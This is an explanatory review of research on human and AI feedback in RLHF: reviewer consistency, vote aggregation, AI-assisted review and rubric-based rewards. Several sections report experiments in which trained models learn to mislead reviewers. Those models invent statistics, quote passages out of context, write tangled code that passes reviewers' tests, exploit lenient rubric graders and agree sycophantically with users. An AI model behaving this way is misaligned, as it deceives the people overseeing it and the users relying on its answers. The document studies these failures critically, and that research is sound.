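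PluriHarms also measures inconsistency differently from the checks described above, because its reviewers never saw the same prompt twice. The researchers took each person's ratings of prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided their variance by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A high ratio means that someone's ratings varied widely within a theme, which can happen for good reasons.

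For example, suppose two reviewers rate five privacy prompts that range from mild to severe. The first gives 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100. The second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same ratings next week. If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, their ratios of actual to expected variance are 0.02 and 0.8. The second reviewer looks far less consistent, but may just be better at telling mild prompts from severe ones.

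The second reviewer's average is also lower, at 60 compared with 95. This could help explain why Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent reviewers were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating. They interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. Alternatively, the measure may score people as less consistent when they think some prompts on a sensitive theme are harmless.

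Filtering reviewers on this measure probably wouldn't remove many more people from one demographic group than another. Age, ethnicity, education, income and politics did not predict the ratio, and women's ratios were only 0.04 higher than men's, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis included 97 reviewers, so it could have missed small effects. But filtering would disproportionately remove permissive reviewers, and a model trained on the remaining labels might refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

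### What happens to a 6–4 vote

Developers who keep all ten reviewers in the poster example still have to turn their votes into a training signal. Considering this pair alone, the three common methods give these results:

| Method | What reaches training | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for the obliging answer | Unlimited |
| Averaging | A 60% preference for the obliging answer | 0.41 |
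| Keeping every label | Six labels for the obliging answer, four for the correction | 0.41 |

Majority vote gives a 6–4 split the same label as a 10–0 split, so widening the score gap always reduces the reward model's penalty. Averaging the votes and keeping every label both lead to the same gap as each other, but averaging discards who voted for what. If a developer keeps every label with an anonymous code for each reviewer, they can later check whether the four dissenters rushed through the task or whether they also prefer corrections in other comparisons.

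Taking the majority vote on each of many similar pairs exaggerates reviewers' overall preference, but only by a finite amount. Suppose 60% of all reviewers prefer the obliging answer, and a different panel of ten judges each pair. The obliging answer wins a majority on 63% of the pairs, the correction wins on 17%, and 20% are ties. If the developer drops the ties, 79% of the remaining labels favour the obliging answer, and the score gap is 1.34, compared with 0.41 if each reviewer's vote were used as a separate label. In the idealised version of RLHF, a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would then agree 62% of the time at β = 1, instead of 39%. Collecting one label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, avoids this distortion. Exaggerating the gap is useful if the dissenting votes are mistakes, but harmful if they express a real objection.

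Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from split votes by training one on the majority labels from MultiPref and another on every label. Where reviewers agreed, the majority-label model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred, compared with 67% for the all-label model. Where most reviewers called the pair a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. Training on every label made the reward model less confident in general, but Zhang and colleagues report that neither model clearly distinguished split votes from agreement.

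The researchers describe the score gaps for split votes as similar to those for agreement, which slightly overstates some of their results. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores had an average gap between the two answers of 1.57 points where reviewers agreed, 0.86 where they mostly saw a tie, and 1.22 where they split, about halfway between the other two. The gap rose to 1.34 for split votes where each answer had strong supporters, although a confident choice is hardest to justify for these pairs.

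A single score per answer can't distinguish a mild preference shared by everyone from a strong preference that divides people. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, Zhang's team trained reward models that predict a range of scores. Given one pair of answers that people disagreed about and one that they agreed about, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify the pair that caused disagreement.

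Finished chatbots seem to give one-sided advice on questions that divide people. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models for advice on their dilemmas and told them to recommend one action. Where people split about evenly, repeated answers from the same model still agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time. The instruction to choose one action doesn't explain why different models chose the same one. Majority-vote labels could be part of the reason, and so could similar training text, but the study was not designed to separate the two.

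## Experiments on what reviewers approve and what they miss

To count reviewers' mistakes, researchers need tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a program works. When people split evenly over a moral dilemma, nobody can say which half is mistaken. Known answers also let researchers test a prediction from the theory of reviewers who see only part of the work, that training on approval can teach a model to appear correct when it is wrong.

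### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, by choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

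The researchers used three reward signals:

- For the reading task, a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages.
- For the same task, a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programs, a simple rule that gave the reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, reviewers had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

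Reviewers then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model wrote each answer before or after RLHF. The 35 readers, hired through Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The ten programmers, who were engineering and computer science students, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one. A verdict of "not sure" counted as a rejection.

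| Task and reward signal | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approvals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approvals are the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The model's accuracy barely changed, so most of the increase in approval did not come from more correct answers.

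Reviewers who are wrong 58.5% of the time do worse than a coin flip. If half the model's answers are right, reviewers went from approving right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones to approving them 17 points less often. Rad and colleagues found that training makes a model worse once this difference is negative, so another round of training on these verdicts would probably do the same.

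Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the output written after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

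### How the wrong answers persuaded

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence was more convincing afterwards. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model invented statistics about their economic benefits, and a reviewer accepted the wrong answer because the numbers seemed to support it. The model also quoted real fragments of a passage out of context. Its faulty reasoning was harder to spot after RLHF because it argued consistently for one answer, whereas before it had sometimes started with one answer and drifted into defending the other.

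The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58%, but it was tidy enough for the reviewer to find the error. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

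Reviewers made these errors even though all of them could earn a bonus for accuracy. Because everyone was offered a bonus, the experiment can't show whether the errors would have been worse without one. The incentive for readers was also fairly weak, since raising their accuracy from 50% to 60% would have earned them an extra 15 cents per question. The programmers' bonuses rewarded false confidence. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty but only $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "not sure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

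### Objections to the experiment

The readers had three minutes with a 3,700-word passage that would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. They could only search it for support, so plausible quotations were bound to be persuasive. The experiment is a fair model of hurried reviewers, including many who rate chatbot answers for free, but not of specialists who spend hours on a task. Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits.

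The reward for code was also artificial, because no person judged the programs used in training. It tracked the reviewers' verdicts reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one reviewer and another. But a fixed rule that checks two easy tests has a more obvious loophole than a varied group of people does, and a model can learn to exploit it more easily.

The most serious criticism concerns the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer for about 86–88% of questions, so on those questions it could raise its score only by arguing better. When they reran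 the training with the general reward model, the trained model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full text accounts for most of the improvement, but the newer model or the new prompts also made some difference.

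According to the ICLR Blogposts version of the critique, the original team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, although the paper should have mentioned it. But it is a poor reason to cut the passages for the model being trained, since a reviewer's lack of time doesn't stop a model from reading the question properly.

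Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they reran only one of the three set-ups. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more persuasive when it is wrong. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result, though the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense code. The original experiment is good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when training rewards persuasion and can't reward accuracy, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In that experiment, models rewarded for true correctness misled reviewers much less.

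### Confident wording

An earlier experiment, in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found one reason why reviewers miss errors. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

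The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported more errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer than usual. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. The researchers' checks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, but the pattern fits the results with persuasive arguments in the later reading task.

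Hosking and colleagues also asked whether a single overall rating captures factual accuracy. One group rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another marked ten types of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the user's request did.

Even reviewers who looked for specific errors let their general impression influence them. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, reviewers marked it as less factual, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Reviewers rated the misplaced answer lower overall more than 97% of the time, which shows they were paying attention. Asking separately about accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that reviewers will ignore an answer's other flaws when they judge it.

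### Reviewers with an AI assistant

An assistant that points out errors might help reviewers who miss them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs so that the errors would be known. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically for around 50 minutes. They caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs, so more time alone would not solve the problem.

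CriticGPT also invented many more problems than people did. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it. They added comments of their own less often, perhaps because a ready-made list discourages reviewers from looking for more problems.

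The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT criticised. If it criticised a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that a second reviewer found without critiques. There was also no list of known errors to check the critiques against, so some reviewers may have accepted invented problems.

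Newer studies separate cases where the assistant is right from cases where it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual reviewers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and unaided reviewers did better. The team tried nine ways of helping reviewers with these harder sentences.

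In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) also chose questions on which the AI was unsure, covering general knowledge, long texts and deception. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations.

| Help shown | Accuracy, without → with help | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
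| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% → 73.3% | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
| The same plus reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | No significant change | About +15 points | Significantly worse |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% → 38.3% | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |

The assistant's verdict helped reviewers when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only the evidence avoided this. Reviewers still had to decide what the evidence meant, and a search can turn up useful sources even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

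Xu and colleagues describe their result as over-reliance, which seems too strong. When the AI was wrong, its suggestions still helped people, though much less, whereas in the fact-checking study people did worse than unaided reviewers. The team's reading of individual responses is better evidence of deference. It found that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was correct. Final accuracy was also barely above the AI's own 37.7%.

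Help can misdirect reviewers even when it doesn't suggest an answer. In another condition, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to people. This helped on some reading and fact-finding tasks but on none of the three deception tasks. For example, the model's questions about a gardening conversation covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

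The best kind of help may also change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round of the fact-checking study, unaided reviewers' accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard cases, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made reviewers less accurate. Some of the earlier benefit may have come from practice. When the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and several reviewers voted on the rest, the system was right 89.3% of the time with unaided reviewers and, in a later round, 91.3% with reviewers who saw evidence. With practised but unaided reviewers, it was right 90.3% of the time.

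### Reviewers who use chatbots unofficially

Some reviewers use AI on their own initiative. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated from recorded keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text that 33–46% of the workers used a language model. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so workers are probably more tempted to use them now. But summarising is especially easy to hand over to a chatbot, and the researchers do not claim that the rate applies to other tasks.

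Wen and colleagues had this problem in a task closer to preference labelling. They removed half of the 20 programmers they first hired, some for careless work and some for cheating, for example by submitting verdicts that read like ChatGPT's. They also disabled copying so that reviewers couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. But a reviewer can still retype a short question or photograph the screen, and someone who only clicks on the better of two answers writes nothing that could be recognised as a chatbot's.

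Many reviewers may consult the same chatbot and adopt its bias, even though it may well give a better verdict than a tired reviewer. Suppose 45% of independent reviewers would choose the obliging answer in the poster example. If a third of all reviewers instead copy a chatbot that always chooses it, the obliging answer's share rises to 63%. The score gap moves from 0.20 in favour of the correction to 0.55 in favour of the obliging answer. Inter-rater agreement also rises, so the labels look more reliable.

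### Judgements with no answer key

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied deference to GPT-4's suggestions on a task with several defensible answers. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, most of them about COVID-19 vaccination in New York, with themes such as trust in community organisations. Five people labelled each excerpt. When reviewers did not see the suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels were applied by a majority. When reviewers saw them, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

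Reviewers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the others, so golden questions on clear cases would not have revealed the change in their labels. That change was large enough to alter what the data appeared to show. For example, the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data was applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed labels and wrongly added ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

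On this task, nobody can say how much of the change was a mistake. GPT-4 may have drawn attention to themes that tired reviewers had overlooked, or reviewers may have accepted any suggestion that sounded plausible. Similarly, if approval of a chatbot's personal advice rises after training, the advice may have become better or only more convincing. Wen and colleagues could tell these explanations apart in their experiment because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer could reasonably take the same rise in approval for progress.

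The error rates from these experiments don't transfer directly to such judgements. A programmer can test code, but a reviewer can't run a test to decide whether a reply to a grieving user is too soft, and so could rely more on tone. Still, a reviewer's own reaction is evidence of whether a reply is comforting, but not of whether a program works.

Many open-ended answers also contain checkable parts. In the poster example, reviewers can check the speed of sound, but whether to correct a parent who didn't ask is a matter of judgement. Developers could follow McAleese and colleagues by inserting a false claim or an invented source into otherwise good advice, then counting how many reviewers notice it with and without an assistant. For matters of judgement, they could collect some verdicts before reviewers see any AI suggestion, so that they can at least measure how much the suggestion changes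 reviewers' verdicts.

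## Experiments on reviewer training, instructions and rubrics

For matters of judgement, which have no answer key, developers can guide reviewers by training them to follow a rule, changing the question they are asked, or writing down the criteria in advance.

### Teaching reviewers a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the first two approaches with a simple game instead of a chatbot. A vehicle on a grid loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Participants learned these values by playing, then looked at pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

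Reviewers could reasonably use different rules to choose between two paths. Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from the goal. Path A takes three moves, collects two coins and ends 13 moves from the goal. Path B takes three moves straight towards the goal and ends 7 moves away. Path A has the better score so far, at −1 against −3, so a reviewer who adds up the points along each path (the partial return) would prefer it. But if there are no other coins, the best possible final score is 36 after path A and 40 after path B, so a reviewer who judges by regret, the points lost through poor decisions, would prefer path B. An algorithm designed for one rule will draw the wrong conclusions from reviewers' choices if they follow the other.

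The researchers tried to make people's choices fit each rule in turn. "Yes" in the table means that the choices fitted the rule significantly better than a comparison group's did.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved towards partial return | Moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each path's value under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
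| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the third test, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged the paths of a spaceship in a game with different point values. Those trained on the regret rule followed it no more closely than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that working out regret and then learning a new game tired these participants, who did report more trouble concentrating. But the untrained group already chose much as the regret rule predicts, so there was little room for improvement.

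Getting reviewers to follow the rule didn't guarantee a better result either. The team estimated the game's point values from each group's choices and checked whether an agent using those estimates played well. Training people on partial return in a single game changed their choices as intended, but the resulting agent played comparatively badly. In a version of the game with random teleports, a reworded question meant to promote a third rule significantly moved people towards regret instead.

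It is hard to know how much of this applies to chatbots. Participants knew exactly what a coin was worth, but nobody has worked out how much correcting a parent is worth compared with doing as asked. A developer would have to decide that before training anyone to apply it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most chatbot training compares single answers, where the differences between their rules largely disappear. Changing the question reviewers are asked is probably the intervention most worth trying, because it is the easiest. In the game, "Which path do you prefer?" was replaced with a question such as "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a chatbot developer could make a similar change with almost no effort.

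### Scores and comparisons

The format of the question matters as well as its wording. An early test, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, comparisons between pairs of the same answers. It then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4 and equal scores are a tie. The two formats gave different results in 58% of human comparisons.

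This figure overstates the conflict. In an earlier version of the analysis, the two formats disagreed in 59% of comparisons but picked opposite winners in only 14%. In the other 45%, one format gave a winner and the other a tie. When both formats gave a winner, they still disagreed about a third of the time, compared with half the time if they had been guessing.

Some of this conflict would have arisen without any change of format. When everyone compared pairs, one reviewer matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half a match. But reviewers' explanations suggest that the format also changed their standards. In one case, people comparing two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers marked the dense one down heavily.

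The format even affected which model looked better after training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model. Human reviewers judged the chosen answers against those of a fixed OpenAI model. When reviewers compared answers, the comparison-based reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one by 5.3. When they scored answers, the comparison-based model raised it by 4.3 points and the score-based one by 5. A developer who tests a model with the same feedback format used to train it may therefore overestimate how much it has improved.

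### What a list of principles leaves open

Written principles for judging which answer is better often conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such principles leave to the reviewer. The study used GPT-4o to decide which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, or whether neither did. The answers came from two public datasets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

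At least two principles favoured different answers in 15–20% of pairs, so the reviewer had to decide which to prioritise. Reviewers of HH-RLHF usually put avoiding racism and sexism above being helpful or obedient, but no principle always took priority.

Even when at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, reviewers chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14–20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. A single principle can create such a "consensus" when the other 20 have no bearing on the pair. The reviewers had also not been asked to follow this list, and they may have had good reasons that it left out.

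The result also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. GPT-4o's choices went against the consensus in less than 1% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. If capable models interpret the same principles differently, a reviewer who disagrees with GPT-4o's interpretation isn't necessarily careless.

Reward models learned reviewers' priorities fairly well. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and ranked the principles by how often each won. The reward models ordered only 14–21% of pairs of principles differently from the reviewers. For the language models then trained with those reward models, the figure was 44–71%, slightly higher than before training. However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them to choose between answers, and a model can learn to write answers that reviewers like without learning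 to judge answers as they do.

### Judging one rule at a time

A developer can ask reviewers about each rule separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice and not making threats (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Reviewers saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these verdicts, and other reward models learned reviewers' general preferences between answers.

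To see whether narrow rules helped, the team had two reviewers independently judge each of 1,078 conversations. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful in general. Narrow rules also made the labels easier to learn from. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a classifier trained on separate rules would rank them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for one trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

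After training, Sparrow broke a particular rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it break that rule. But reviewers who judge conversations one at a time cannot catch a pattern that appears only across many of them. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning increased its bias on a test of gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

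OpenAI later used a model to make the rule-by-rule judgements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, point out that without precise instructions, reviewers' labels can make a model overcautious or judgemental. Their AI grader checked answers against rules such as not being judgemental when refusing, so they needed only a small amount of human data. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. However, the comparison changed both how precise the instructions were and who applied them, and more precise instructions might have improved the human labels too.

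### Satisfying the wording of a rubric

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation. Most current rubrics are written for a particular request, and they can cover quality as well as safety. In HealthBench, for example, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 medical conversations. The reward is usually the share of the available points that an answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

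Here w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how adding up points lets easy criteria make up for a missed important one. With a three-point criterion for correcting false statements, the correction in the poster example beat the obliging answer by 5 points to 3. Suppose the rubric also had four one-point criteria for tone and presentation. If the obliging answer meets all four and the correction meets one, the obliging answer wins by 7 to 6, even though correcting the mistake is still worth more points than any other criterion. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns no points from a group unless it meets every criterion in it.

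The most detailed study of models gaming rubrics is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI. They trained small models on medical and science questions, using automatically generated rubrics from a public collection. They used either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), then checked the grades with a panel of three leading models. Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. The weak one agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and its errors tended to be lenient. On science questions, it wrongly accepted 20% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

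The model learned to exploit this leniency during training. The researchers looked at criteria the grader had newly marked as met since the previous check and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. The strong grader made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but in almost the same proportions. Rubric authors could reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

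Using a strong grader did not ensure that training improved the answers overall. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

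Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for accuracy or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could mislead. Even in the doctors' rubrics for HealthBench, 76% of the weight was for including something. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not test it by retraining with different weights. The judges that preferred the original, shorter answers were also models and may share some blind spots. However, their preference is notable because AI judges have often favoured longer answers.

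Recent proposals try to fix rubrics at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains repeatedly on the same rubric, but this can't add criteria that were missing from the original.

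More detailed guidelines can also make results worse. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of having a model label preference data, then trained on each set of labels. Scoring one answer at a time without guidelines led to the best average result, 43.5, against 40.3 for comparing pairs with detailed guidelines and explanations. But almost two-thirds of that difference appeared when the team switched from single answers to pairs, before adding any guidelines. Making the guidelines more detailed lowered the average by 0.9 points, and models had written those guidelines, so this is weak evidence against rubrics written carefully by experts.

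### Rubrics that reward support

A rubric can also reward sycophancy without mentioning it. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. For each value, the team also made a paired rubric that favoured its opposite. They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps, each with a different rubric.

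Models trained on the rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for models trained on rubrics that stressed the opposites. Stressing the value gave the higher rate for all 20 values, by 2.95 points on average and by almost 6 points for supportiveness, the largest gap. A model trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so stressing the values added only about 2 points.

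The effect was small, but it grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and had not levelled off by the end. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to make AI graders favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that an innocent-sounding rubric can teach a model to agree inappropriately, but not how often this happens in practice.

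### A preference for sycophancy in the weights

A detailed rubric can also reveal this kind of preference. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, of which they used 89. Three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each ranked a set of answers using the constitution as a guide and scored the same answers on every criterion. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. This resembles Sharma and colleagues' regression on human choices, except that Gaebler and colleagues used the weights as the reward for further training.

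Sycophancy can't be judged from an answer alone, because the model might have agreed with the user even without knowing the user's opinion. The grader compared each answer with new answers to the same request without that opinion. An answer counted as more sycophantic if its substance differed from that of the new answers.

Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Because the preference was now expressed as a weight on a named criterion, the researchers could change it to a penalty. They selected the highest-scoring answers under the new weights and trained each model to imitate them.

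They then asked the trained models to rate the same text out of five twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. It did not disappear, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

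When Gaebler and colleagues used the same method to increase the weight on fulfilling requests, all three models became more helpful but also more harmful. The method doesn't determine the right weight, but developers have to choose it openly instead of letting the balance result from thousands of separate labels.

The preference for sycophancy came from Gemma's own rankings, so these results are not direct evidence about human reviewers, although the method could be applied to their labels. The models also learned from a fixed pool of answers. Reinforcement learning, which lets a model search for new ways to raise its score, would be a harder test, and most of the problems Mahmoud and colleagues found occurred there.

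### Whose bias a rubric carries

Gaebler and colleagues provide the best evidence that rubrics can remove reviewers' bias. They altered the preference labels for a task in which a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, making the labels increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little.

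This worked because the rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently but none for which of them benefited, so the reward model had almost no way to learn that the labels favoured stereotypes. This protects only against biases that the rubric cannot express. In Gemma's case, the reward model learned a preference for agreeing with the user because the rubric had a criterion for it, and the preference would have remained if nobody had checked that criterion's weight.

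The same restriction can also keep reviewers' good judgement out of the reward. Suppose 90 of 100 reviewers prefer the correction in the poster example, but the rubric has no criterion for accuracy or for correcting mistakes. No choice of weights can fully express their preference, and the obliging answer may get the higher reward because it is shorter. An ordinary reward model could have learned from those 90 labels.

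So it is more accurate to say that rubrics move bias from the reviewers to the rubric's author. How much this matters depends on how many authors there are. If hundreds of experts each write rubrics for a few requests, their habits will partly cancel out, as reviewers' do, but if one person or model writes them all, that author's habits affect every score. Versions of Claude Opus wrote the rubrics in both the Bhattacharjee and Gaebler experiments.

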